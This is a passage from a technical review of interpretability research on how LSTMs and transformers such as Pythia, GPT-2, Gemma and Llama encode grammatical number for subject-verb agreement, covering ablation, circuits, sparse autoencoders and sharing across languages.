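Ablating any single unit did little to reduce accuracy on easy sentences such as "the boys greet", so the LSTM must also encode number elsewhere. To check, Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe on the subject using every unit except the two number units, then tested it at later words in sentences with an attractor. The probe still predicted the subject's number correctly at the second "the". At the attractor its predictions were almost always wrong, which means that most of the number information in these units was now about the attractor.

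They identified ten such short-range units in the second layer. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing ten random units. The LSTM therefore has two ways to choose a verb. The number units carry the subject's number over a distance, while the short-range units supply the number of the last noun, which is correct only when no attractor intervenes.

The number units and the short-range units can conflict. Lakretz and colleagues observed that the number units almost always held the right number, even when the LSTM chose the wrong verb, and suggest that the short-range units may have outweighed them. This could also explain a result from Giulianelli and colleagues, who studied the same LSTM. In the sentences it got wrong, their probes' accuracy fell below chance after the attractor. A probe that reads the whole memory cell would pick up the short-range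 units along with the number units, so it could output the attractor's number even though the cell still held the subject's.

### Single neurons in transformers

Transformers have no memory cells, but single neurons can still affect agreement. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) looked for such neurons in GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet. They set one neuron at a time to the value it would have had with a subject of the other number, then measured the change in the ratio of the wrong verb form's probability to the right one's.

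In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the results depended on whether the verb came directly after the subject. If it did, as in "the athlete confuses", the effects of the strongest neurons grew towards the last layer. If even one adverb intervened, as in "the kids gently admire", they peaked at the input and in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Finlayson and colleagues infer two mechanisms. But when the verb comes next, the subject's own vector produces the prediction, so nothing has to move. After "gently", a head must first bring the number over from "kids". The two patterns may therefore reflect one mechanism with and without this transfer. (XLNet showed a single pattern, which they attribute to its training on many different word orders.)

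Sentence types with similar structure shared more of their most important neurons, at least in one late layer of GPT-2 Medium. In larger models, the strongest neurons had weaker effects, and the effects were spread over more layers. The same method gave no consistent results for attention heads. Finlayson and colleagues recommended intervening on groups of neurons and heads in future work, since their effects may only appear when they are changed together.

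### Necessity and sufficiency

A set of components that together carry out most of a given behaviour is called a circuit. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, searched for the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b, a transformer with about a billion parameters, and in ten copies of the smaller Pythia-410m. They used minimal pairs such as "the guard near the doctors" and "the guards near the doctors". For each opening, they measured

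gap = log [P(verb that fits the original subject) / P(verb that fits the other subject)]

and averaged it over 192 pairs. In the final Pythia-1b the gap was 3.48, so the right verb was typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. For the other opening in each pair the gap was −3.48, because there the second verb is the right one.

Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when mean ablation removes the circuit. Their final circuit consists of 18 neurons and one attention head, and removing it reduced the gap to 0.76:

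necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

Sufficiency measures patching. Yao and colleagues gave the circuit the activity it has on the other opening, which turned the gap into −2.29. A complete switch to the other verb would have meant a change from 3.48 to −3.48:

sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 5.77 / 6.96 = 83%

Neither figure is a percentage of sentences. Even without the circuit, the right verb was typically about twice as probable as the wrong one, so the model could still have favored the right verb in most sentences. "Sufficient" is also too strong a word, because the rest of the model keeps working normally during patching. A high score means that the circuit can override the rest of the model, not that it could choose verbs alone.

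### A circuit that changes after the model has learned agreement

Both kinds of model learned agreement early. At step 512 of 143,000, they always preferred singular verbs and so got less than 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000, Pythia-1b got 99.0% right. At the end of training it got 94.8% right, and all its errors involved attractors.

The components behind this steady performance kept changing. At several points in training, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject by multiplying each neuron's activity by the gap's sensitivity to a small change in that activity. This is only an estimate, so they then intervened on the top-ranked neurons to find the smallest set that was at least 50% necessary and sufficient. They scored each attention head by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. The table shows the results for Pythia-1b, whose layers run from 0 to 15.

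| Training step | Subject neurons needed | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49% | 31% | below 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

Two attention heads in layer 15 carried grammatical number at first, and a head in layer 13 later replaced them as the main route. The count of neurons involved fell steeply up to step 18,000 but was higher afterwards. These counts are rough because Yao and colleagues tested only groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and estimated the values in between. The count also fell in most of the ten copies of Pythia-410m, in one case from 766 to 12, but it jumped in two copies whose training had problems. The leading head changed in six of the ten copies.

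Many of the neurons in Pythia-1b stayed the same during training, but the attention head that carried most of their effect changed. Of the 21 neurons in the group at step 18,000, 18 were still in the final group. To find which head carried a neuron's effect, Yao and colleagues patched the neuron twice, the second time preventing one head from passing on the change. The part of the effect that disappeared must have gone through that head. Most of the effect went through head 7 of layer 15 early in training and through head 7 of layer 13 by the end.

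The model's accuracy alone would not have revealed that the circuit reorganised after step 2,000. Yao and colleagues don't know what causes the reorganisation, but they suggest that the early circuit forms from whatever features happen to be useful and then serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one.

### Eighteen neurons and one head

The final circuit in Pythia-1b has three stages. Ten neurons at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, respond to plural nouns. Head 7 of layer 13 then carries number from the subject to the last word before the verb. There, eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 adjust the scores of the verb forms. Three of the eight raise the right form's score relative to the wrong form's, and the other five lower it. Removing those five increased the gap by 24.7%.

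Most of the circuit's effect comes from the head, which alone is 67% necessary and 68% sufficient. Adding the circuit's neurons raises these figures to 78% and 83%. When Yao and colleagues instead used the head with all the neurons in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, necessity rose only to 83% and sufficiency to 88%. They also left the circuit unchanged and gave all the other neurons in those layers and positions their activity from a sentence with the opposite number. The gap stayed at 3.54.

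Within the head, number takes up a single dimension. Yao and colleagues trained a direction in the head's 256-dimensional output at the last word to control the verb. Changing only the position along that direction was 71% sufficient, slightly more than changing the whole output. This direction probably also carries number in ordinary sentences, although training can find directions that work through a path such sentences never use. Replacing the other 255 dimensions with their averages did not reduce the gap, as it would have if the head's normal contribution lay there.

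Yao and colleagues found the circuit with sentences like the first one in this table and then tested it on the others.

| Opening | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| The guard | 67% | 78% |
| 80 sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also worked with 13 new subjects (82% sufficiency) and 36 new pairs of verb forms (85%). Adding adjectives or an introductory phrase made little difference. These results are good evidence that the circuit isn't tied to the nouns and verbs in the original sentences.

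The patch failed when an adverb came before the verb. After "the guard near the doctors often", sufficiency was only 42%, and on average the patched model still slightly preferred the original verb. Yao and colleagues suggest that the last eight neurons may work only directly after a noun phrase. But the head alone reached 68% on the original sentences, so if it still works normally after an adverb, that can't be the whole explanation. Some of the information about number may take another route in these sentences. Activity from the shortest opening, "the guard", also had a weaker effect in longer sentences, with a sufficiency of 53% to 59%, although activity from longer sentences worked well in "the guard".

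Yao and colleagues built the circuit partly by hand. They assembled 21 candidates from high-ranking neurons and a few picked by other means, then dropped the three that mattered least. The remaining 18 all rank in the top 35 under two other scoring methods, so another researcher would probably have started with a similar list but might have stopped at a different size. They left out head 2 of layer 15 and the neurons at the preposition, both of which carry some information about number. They also excluded the subject's first MLP, because ablating it damaged the model's predictions in general. The circuit therefore explains how number gets from the subject to the verb, but not how the model recognises that "guards" is plural.

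### The GPT-2 verb circuit

A similar search in GPT-2 Small produced a much larger circuit. In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, Africa (2025) tested the model on openings such as "Alice", which needs "walks", and "Alice and Bob", which needs "walk". Africa ranked the model's 144 attention heads by the effect of patching each one, then added them to the circuit in that order, keeping those that improved accuracy. To test a circuit, Africa resample-ablated every head outside it.

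| Setting | Heads in the circuit | Circuit's accuracy | Full model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 12 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Alice and Bob | 23 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Plurals, negation, past tense and other complications combined | 125 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Twelve heads seem to do nearly as well as the whole model in the first setting, but this is weak evidence of a circuit for number. All the right answers there are singular, so heads that always favoured singular verbs would have scored 100%. With plural subjects, 23 heads did barely better than chance. Scoring the two settings together as minimal pairs would have shown whether the heads were biased towards singular verbs. Africa also warns that many of the heads may simply attend to the first word, which is usually the subject in these openings.

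The contrast between 125 heads and a single head doesn't mean that GPT-2 handles number less efficiently than Pythia. Africa's test is much stricter, because the circuit has to work while all the other heads receive misleading input, whereas Yao and colleagues left the other heads intact. Africa also considered only attention heads, so the search could not have found neurons like the 18 in Pythia. Many of the heads in the largest circuit deal with complications other than number.

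### Why a circuit need not be complete or unique

Suppose two attention heads both copy the subject's number to the last word, and either is enough to produce the right verb. Ablating one head at a time will miss both, because the remaining head still produces the right verb. Adding heads until the model performs well will produce a circuit that includes whichever of the two is added first and leaves out the other.

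Models contain backup components that compensate when another component is removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* shows how to measure this. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's lead but removing it lowers that lead by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines GPT-2 Small, where three main heads copy a name to the end of a sentence and eight other heads are known backups. The backups rank near the bottom of all the heads when each head is ablated alone, but near the top once the three main heads are gone.

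According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), some components already oppose the main heads in the intact model, so not all of this is a reaction to damage. If their opposition depends on the main heads' output, removing those heads removes the opposition too, and the resulting loss understates how much the heads contribute. The five opposing neurons in Pythia-1b could have this effect. If they do, the head in layer 13 contributes more than its necessity of 67% suggests.

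Backups may also explain why heads that attend to the subject can matter so little. GPT-2 Small has four heads that often attend from a verb to its subject. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, forced all four to attend to the wrong noun in sentences like "the flower by the bed is", then compared the probabilities of "blooming" and "made". On a scale where 1 means the model continues as if "flower" were the subject and 0 as if "bed" were, the average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. This effect was not significantly larger than that of redirecting four random heads, although a second measure, based on the whole vocabulary, showed a difference. The experiment tests the words after the verb rather than the verb's number, but it is still a good reason not to add a head to a circuit just because of where it attends.

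Models with the same design can route number information differently. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports on tiny transformers, with two layers and one head, trained on agreement. Blocking attention from the verb's position to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of them. In a fourth, which started from different random weights, some of the information about the subject's number passed through the first layer, so blocking the second layer alone did not reduce accuracy to chance.

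Several different circuits can also do the same job in one model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for agreement circuits in five Pythia models by automatically deleting connections that had little effect on the output. They ran the search separately on sentences with common and rare words. The circuits for the two groups contained different connections, but each also worked on the other group, and the connections that most circuits shared were nearly as accurate by themselves. In a simpler copying task, even repeated runs on words of similar frequency gave different circuits. A difference between two circuits is therefore weak evidence that the model works in two different ways. The evidence for the change of heads in Pythia-1b is stronger, because Yao and colleagues tested every head directly at each stage.

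Yavuz tested how many different subsets of a small group of neurons can change a model's answer. One question was a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar", and patching 12 neurons made a model answer "Simba" instead. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In one model, patching four neurons was enough to change the answer to this riddle. Across three models, patching the full group changed the model's preference in 28 cases. In 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it.

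Nobody has yet tested every subset of the neurons involved in agreement. The 18 neurons in Pythia-1b have 262,144 subsets, and Yao and colleagues need one or two seconds to measure the necessity or sufficiency of each subset. At that speed, a single processor would take three to six days to measure necessity for all of them, and as long again for sufficiency. The results would show whether the model needs all ten of the neurons that respond to plural subjects, or whether any five would be enough.

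## What form the encoding of number takes and how widely it is shared

Yao and colleagues found a circuit in Pythia-1b whose neurons at the subject all respond to plural nouns. The LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied has one unit for singular subjects and another for plural ones. Either arrangement can produce the right verb, because a model with a signal only for plurals can treat every noun without that signal as singular. This kind of encoding is a marked plural, which linguists call "privative".

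### What each encoding predicts

Let d be the score of "is" minus the score of "are", and suppose that a model gives d = 2 after a singular subject and d = −2 after a plural one. At least three encodings would do this:

marked plural: d = 2 − 4P, where P is 1 for plural nouns and 0 for singular ones

two signals: d = 2S − 2P, where S is 1 only for singular nouns and P is 1 only for plural ones

two-way axis: d = 2A, where A is +1 for singular nouns and −1 for plural ones

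All three lead to the same verbs, and a linear probe can read number perfectly from each. They differ once a researcher changes the signals. The table shows d after each change.

| Encoding | Plural noun, all signals set to 0 | Singular noun, all signals set to 0 | Singular noun, P or A set to its plural value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked plural | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Two signals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-way axis | 0 | 0 | −2 |

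If a model marks only the plural, it confidently predicts a singular verb after a noun with no number signal. With the other encodings, it favors neither verb form.

A two-way axis (A = 1 for singular, −1 for plural) is hard to tell apart from a marked plural (P = 0 for singular, 1 for plural). Since A = 1 − 2P, both lie along the same line and differ only in where zero is. A probe can't distinguish them, because its constant b absorbs the shift. Mean ablation can't either, because on a balanced test it sets P to 0.5, which leaves number undecided under either encoding. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find out which value the rest of the model treats as "no signal".

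### A singular default in an LSTM

If a model treats nouns as singular by default, it has to store that default somewhere other than in the vector for the subject. In an LSTM, the obvious place is the bias terms, the constants that each gate adds to its weighted sums in every sentence.

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, measured how much these constants contribute in the LSTM from Gulordava's group. Their method splits each hidden state into a part that comes from a chosen source, such as the subject, and a part that comes from everything else. Word scores are weighted sums of the hidden state, so they split in the same way:

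score = contribution of the source + contribution of everything else + output constant

Because the gates are not simple sums, Jumelet and colleagues calculated how much each input adds when it joins the others, averaged over every order in which the inputs could join. They then compared the verb forms using one source's contribution and the output constant. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

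| Sentence | Full LSTM | Subject only | Gate constants only | Subject without gate constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
| The boys greet | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| The boys near Pat greet | 68.9 | 98.3 | 1.3 | 99.9 |

The gate constants strongly favour singular verbs, whatever the subject, but a plural subject overrides them. In the last row, the contribution of "boys" alone almost always selects "greet", so the LSTM still had the subject's number when a name such as "Pat" led it to choose the wrong verb.

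Singular subjects may also have a signal of their own. When Jumelet and colleagues left out the gate constants and the output constants, singular subjects still led to the right verb in 84% to 91% of sentences. That fits the singular unit that Lakretz and colleagues found in the same LSTM. But the result depends on how the method assigns contributions. An earlier version, which always counted the constants first, gave 8% and 14% instead of the 70% and 61% in the last column. The default itself appeared in both versions and in Google's large LSTM.

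Frequency doesn't explain why this LSTM defaults to singular verbs, since plural forms of the tested verbs were more than five times as common in the training text. Lakretz and colleagues had suggested that it defaults to plural forms like "greet" because they are so common. The output constants do favour plural forms, but the gate constants favour singular ones more strongly.

Jumelet and colleagues found that the LSTM similarly defaults to the pronoun "he". This time the default is the more common word, nearly four times as common as "she". The LSTM preferred "he" 1.2% of the time after sentences about two women, but 84.6% of the time after sentences about two people in stereotypically female jobs, such as nurse and housekeeper.

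### Sparse autoencoders

A transformer has no single unit that a researcher can simply label "plural". Its vector for a noun holds number, meaning and much else, and one entry often takes part in several of these. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites such a vector as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one property. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) sets out a common version, which has three steps:

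encode: z = W_enc (x − b)

keep the top k: set all but the k largest entries of z to zero

decode: reconstruction = W_dec z + b

Here x is the hidden state, z has one entry for each feature, and b is a constant vector that starts near the typical hidden state. Training adjusts the two matrices and b to minimize the squared distance between x and its reconstruction. It doesn't use labels such as "plural", so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

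Suppose that x = (1.3, 1.6), that b is zero and that k is 1. The dictionary has four features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Encoding multiplies x by each direction and gives

z = (1.3, 1.6, 2.06, −0.08)

The next step keeps only the third feature. Decoding gives 2.06 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.24, 1.65), which is close to x. If this feature is active on "keys", "dogs" and "children" but not on "key", "dog" and "child", a researcher would label it "plural noun". Real dictionaries have thousands of features or more, and k is typically a few dozen.

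Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits out of such features, including circuits for subject-verb agreement. Patching every feature separately would take too long, so they estimated the effects from slopes, much as Yao and colleagues did to rank neurons. The simplest version multiplies the slope of the verb preference with respect to a feature by the difference between the feature's values on the two sentences. A few passes through the model give the estimates for all features. The agreement circuits in Pythia-70m and Gemma 2 2B had fewer than 250 components, but Yao and colleagues point out that later work found equally small circuits made of ordinary MLP activations. The main reason to use an autoencoder is therefore that its features are easier to interpret.

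### Plural features in three transformers

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders to test whether transformers mark both singular and plural. They studied Pythia-70m, a six-layer model, in detail. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they examined only the starting vectors, before any layer has processed the sentence.

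They wanted to measure number in general rather than the choice between "is" and "are", which may also depend on whether a form like "is running" fits the sentence. Their score therefore uses 367 verbs. They kept only verbs whose singular and plural forms are both single tokens, and excluded words like "houses" that are often nouns. The core of the score is

score = sum of weight × log [P(singular form) / P(plural form)]

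weight = −1 / log [P(singular form) + P(plural form)]

A verb whose two forms have a combined probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.43, and one with a combined probability of 0.001 gets 0.14. Likely verbs therefore count for more, but less likely verbs still affect the score. By contrast, the model-weighted score that Newman and colleagues proposed depends almost entirely on the most likely verbs. Two further factors reduce the score if an intervention changes the total probability of a verb's two forms or of all non-verbs.

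Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for candidate features whose values after singular and plural subjects hardly overlapped. This check was necessary because one feature strongly promoted plural verbs when they added it at the end of openings like "the man that the dog sees", but in ordinary sentences its value there followed the number of "dog". The model therefore could not have been using it to match the verb to "man".

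They then patched each feature between the subjects of paired sentences, such as "the man in the park" and "the men in the park". Singularising strength is the share of the score difference that the patch recovers in the plural sentence, and pluralising strength is the share it recovers in the singular one. A strength of 1 means changing this one feature has the same effect as changing the noun. The table shows both strengths, singularising first, for the most effective feature in each model's starting vectors.

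| Model | The man that the dog sees | The man in the park | The man that the dog (verb for "dog") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

Suppose the score is 2 for a singular subject and −2 for a plural one. With Gemma's 0.56, singularising "men" raises the score from −2 to −2 + 0.56 × 4 = 0.24, which slightly favours singular verbs. With 0.26, pluralising "man" lowers it only from 2 to 0.96, which still favours singular verbs. In Llama, only pluralising changes which verb is favoured. It lowers the score to −0.76, while singularising raises it only to −0.16, which still favours plural verbs.

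All the features in the table are more active on plural nouns than on singular ones, as were all the other effective features that Solinsky and Pakhomov found in the starting vectors of Gemma and Pythia on these sentences. In Gemma and Llama they tested every feature in the dictionary, because the faster estimate based on slopes had missed important ones. Gemma and Llama each had one dominant plural feature, while Pythia had up to eight of similar strength, which divided plural nouns partly by meaning. One was most active on words for people, such as "teachers" and "farmers", another on words for objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and a third on words to do with art, learning and religion, such as "songs" and "saints".

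Solinsky and Pakhomov also traced the number signal through to the verb in Pythia-70m. A feature in the final matrix, which turns hidden states into word scores, raises the scores of singular verbs such as "includes" and "contains". This feature is active by default, and a plural noun's main effect is to suppress it. A separate feature raises the scores of plural verbs, but it matters less. This pattern is expected if the plural is the marked form, although Solinsky and Pakhomov did not establish what activates the singular feature.

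A marked plural would also make interference one-sided, since a singular noun would carry no signal that could affect the wrong verb. Pythia-70m shows a similar pattern. When the main subject is plural, the model copies a feature that promotes plural verbs to every word of the relative clause that follows. In "the boys that the mother", this favours a plural verb after "mother", where the correct verb is singular. Removing the feature from "mother" strengthened the preference for singular verbs. Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that this is why the model does worse on "the lawyers that the minister" than on "the lawyer that the ministers". The LSTM differs, since the singular name "Pat" caused many errors.

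### How strong the evidence for a marked plural is

Solinsky and Pakhomov support their conclusion with the difference in strength between singularising and pluralising, and with the scarcity of singular features. The difference in strength is the weaker argument, because the two changes move a noun's vector the same distance in opposite directions, so their unequal effects must arise in later layers. In the simple marked plural described earlier, the two changes would be equally effective.

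A marked plural could produce unequal strengths if later layers suppressed the singular default only when several plural features were present together. Removing any one of them would then bring the default back, while adding one to a singular noun would not be enough to suppress it. The results for Pythia-70m fit this explanation. On sentences like "the man that the dog sees", the singularising strengths of its eight features add up to 3.6, far more than the 1 expected if each contributed a separate share, while their pluralising strengths add up to only 0.79. But in Llama, pluralising was as strong or stronger for most features, so this explanation doesn't apply there.

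There are also exceptions to the scarcity of singular features. Llama has one singular feature, with a strength of 0.32 in both directions, but the feature matters only when the subject is inside a relative clause. Solinsky and Pakhomov found singular noun features in Pythia-70m when they used longer sentences. They also found a singular feature at the word after the subject, such as "that". This feature inhibits a feature for plural verbs until a plural subject suppresses the singular feature.

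The autoencoder itself could also cause the scarcity. Its training favours features with values of zero or above, so one feature can't easily represent both ends of a two-way axis. *AbsTopK* (2025) shows that such an autoencoder either splits the axis into two features or loses one side completely. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that splitting uses twice as many dictionary entries.

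If the autoencoder loses one side, it is likely to be the more common one. Suppose a model represents number on an axis, with singular at +1 and plural at −1, and 90% of nouns are singular. The average is then 0.8. After the autoencoder subtracts this average, singular nouns are at 0.2 and plural nouns are at −1.8. A plural feature would have a value of 1.8 and usually be among the top k, but a singular feature would have a value of 0.2 and usually be dropped. The dictionary would contain only a plural feature, even though the model represents both singular and plural.

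Solinsky and Pakhomov know that the training discourages negative values, and they take the plural features it produces as a sign that singular is unmarked. An autoencoder that allows negative values would be a useful check on this interpretation, though it may not reconstruct hidden states more accurately. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), allowing negative values reduced reconstruction error by 30% to 40% on artificial data but increased it on hidden states from Pythia-160M.

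There is good evidence that models mark both singular and plural nearer the verb, and it doesn't depend on an autoencoder. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found a neuron in Gemma 2B that is positive after plural subjects and negative after singular ones. Positive values make plural verbs more likely, and negative values make singular verbs more likely. At zero the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream, so it marks both numbers rather than marking the plural and leaving the singular as the default. It can do this because Gemma's design lets neurons take large negative values. A neuron in a standard MLP can't, so it would need a second neuron or a default for the other number.

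A model could mark only the plural on nouns, with singular as the default, and still signal both singular and plural at the verb, especially since BERT encodes number separately for nouns and verbs. A marked plural is the best current explanation for nouns in Pythia-70m and Gemma 2 2B, but the evidence for it is weaker in Llama.

### Sharing across constructions

In the experiments by Solinsky and Pakhomov, each larger model's main plural feature worked in all three sentence types. Later processing in Pythia-70m depended on the sentence. For example, the model used one feature for plural verbs only when other words came between the subject and the verb. The encoding on the noun thus seems more widely shared than the route from the noun to the verb.

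*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of grammar, using all 67 sets of minimal pairs in BLiMP. It tests seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. A unit is one entry of the hidden state at one layer. For each set, the researchers compared the size of each unit's activity at the end of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then selected the 1% of units where it differed most clearly. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 1,600 units, so they selected 768 units per set.

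The selection was reliable. Selecting units separately from each half of a set's sentences gave 63% to 95% of the same units, compared with 1% by chance. The table shows the percentage overlap between selections from different sets, averaged over the models.

| Type of agreement | Sets of the same type | Other types of agreement | Other grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("these keys") | 68.9 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
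| Subject and verb ("the keys are") | 40.3 | 23.2 | 6.8 |
| Pronoun and antecedent ("the girls saw themselves") | 23.1 | 15.3 | 5.7 |

Different types of agreement share two to four times as many units with each other as with the rest of the grammar. No unit was selected for all 67 sets, which is evidence against a general grammar detector in the models. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category for the models.

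Their control for meaning makes this less certain. They replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with other words of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the grammar. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%, which is more than the overlap between agreement and other grammar and only slightly less than the 15.3% in the last row. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to any unexpected word.

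Even a large overlap doesn't prove that two tasks use the same encoding. Suppose a model finds the subject's number from u + v and a pronoun's gender from u − v, where u and v are the activities of two units. The overlap is 100%, but raising both activities by the same amount changes only the number. The study also ignores whether a unit's activity is positive or negative, so a unit that works in opposite ways in two tasks would count as shared. A small overlap can also mislead, because a unit just below the 1% cut-off counts as unshared. However, the main pattern was similar with cut-offs of 0.5% and 5%.

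Ablation shows that the selected units affect accuracy, but not that sharing them across sentence types matters. Setting the selected 1% to zero lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma. With 5% of the units, the loss was 15.2 points, compared with 12.7 for random units, so most of that loss probably came from general damage to the model. Each of these tests removed units and measured accuracy on the same type of sentence. A test of sharing would find a number direction using subject-verb agreement, as in "the keys are", and check whether reversing it makes the model prefer "itself" to "themselves".

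### Sharing across languages

Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their analysis in Russian and Chinese, using the multilingual model Gemma 3 4B. Units for Russian agreement overlapped with units for English agreement by about 10% on average, and with units for other English grammar by about 5%. For Chinese and English agreement, the average overlap was 2.2%. When the Chinese sentences tested the number of pronouns, the overlap was 1.0%, the level expected by chance.

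They also compared units for subject-verb number agreement in 90 languages. Serbo-Croatian and Czech shared 72% of these units, while Tamil and Breton shared none. Among the 57 languages for which they had complete descriptions of the grammar, pairs with more similar grammar tended to share more units (a correlation of 0.46). This is weaker evidence than 1,586 independent pairs would provide, because each language appears in dozens of pairs. Languages with similar grammar often have similar vocabulary too, which could also lead a model to use the same units.

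Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for shared features instead of shared units. They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of two models with 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, which learned mostly from English, and Aya 23, which its developers designed for 23 languages. They trained a probe for each grammatical property in each language and identified the 32 features that most influenced each probe. The overlap between languages was as high as 50%, and it was greater for properties that many languages have, such as number.

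Brinkmann and colleagues then removed every feature that was among the top 32 in at least two languages. In Llama, this lowered the probes' average accuracy to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the quarter of these features that most languages shared lowered it almost as much, to 64%. The probes therefore depend on shared features, but the model itself might not. The probes also read the summed hidden states of all the words in a sentence, so they could detect a plural without identifying which noun was plural.

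The autoencoders may exaggerate how much languages share features. They were trained on mostly English text, so they may have had to represent other languages with features learned from English. To test whether the models use the features, Brinkmann and colleagues changed the features' values while the models translated between languages including French, German and Turkish. They report that this changed the number, gender or tense of the output with few side effects.

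Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested directly whether two languages use the same number signal. In Gemma 2B, activation patching led them to the same attention head, head 7 of layer 13, for both English and Spanish. The main head in Pythia-1b, an unrelated model, has the same layer and head numbers by coincidence. The Gemma head writes the subject's number to the last word before the verb, where neurons such as the two-way neuron described earlier read it. Most of the variation in the head's output lay along one direction, which separated singular from plural subjects.

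They calculated this direction from English sentences and added it to the head's output on Spanish ones. The model then produced plural verbs for singular Spanish subjects. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect, and the most likely words other than verbs mostly stayed the same. This is much better evidence of a shared encoding than overlap, because a direction calculated from English changed the number of Spanish verbs as expected.

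The result is limited to closely related models and to two languages that both mark number on verbs. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found similar heads in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, but in Gemma 2 2B the English direction completely reversed the Spanish choice only for plural subjects. The last layer of Gemma 2B also contributed more in Spanish, partly through neurons specific to languages other than English. The languages seem to share the number signal but not all of the processing that uses it to choose a verb form. Some of that processing is shared across languages even in the small Pythia-70m, whose feature for plural verbs also promotes the French *sont* ("are") and the Italian *hanno* ("have").

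Boguraev and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a larger scale, with 15 languages in total and models outside the Gemma family. The directions they trained to control the verb worked even between languages with different scripts, so shared tokens can't fully explain the transfer.

The effect was weaker the more two languages differed in grammar. Whether they belonged to the same language family predicted its strength less reliably. In the one model whose training data Boguraev and colleagues could examine, the amount of text in a language had little to do with how well its number direction transferred to other languages (a correlation of 0.18), although they had expected more text to help. Directions transferred best both to and from the languages whose grammar was closest to that of the others. These correlations come from only 7 to 13 languages, too few to separate the effect of grammatical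 similarity from the effects of shared tokens and related words, which go together with it.

A direction can work in two languages even if the model represents their number systems differently. Arabic, for example, has a dual for exactly two things as well as a singular and a plural. As Boguraev and colleagues point out, a direction trained on English might work less well in Arabic for that reason, but the test would not show how the model represents the dual.
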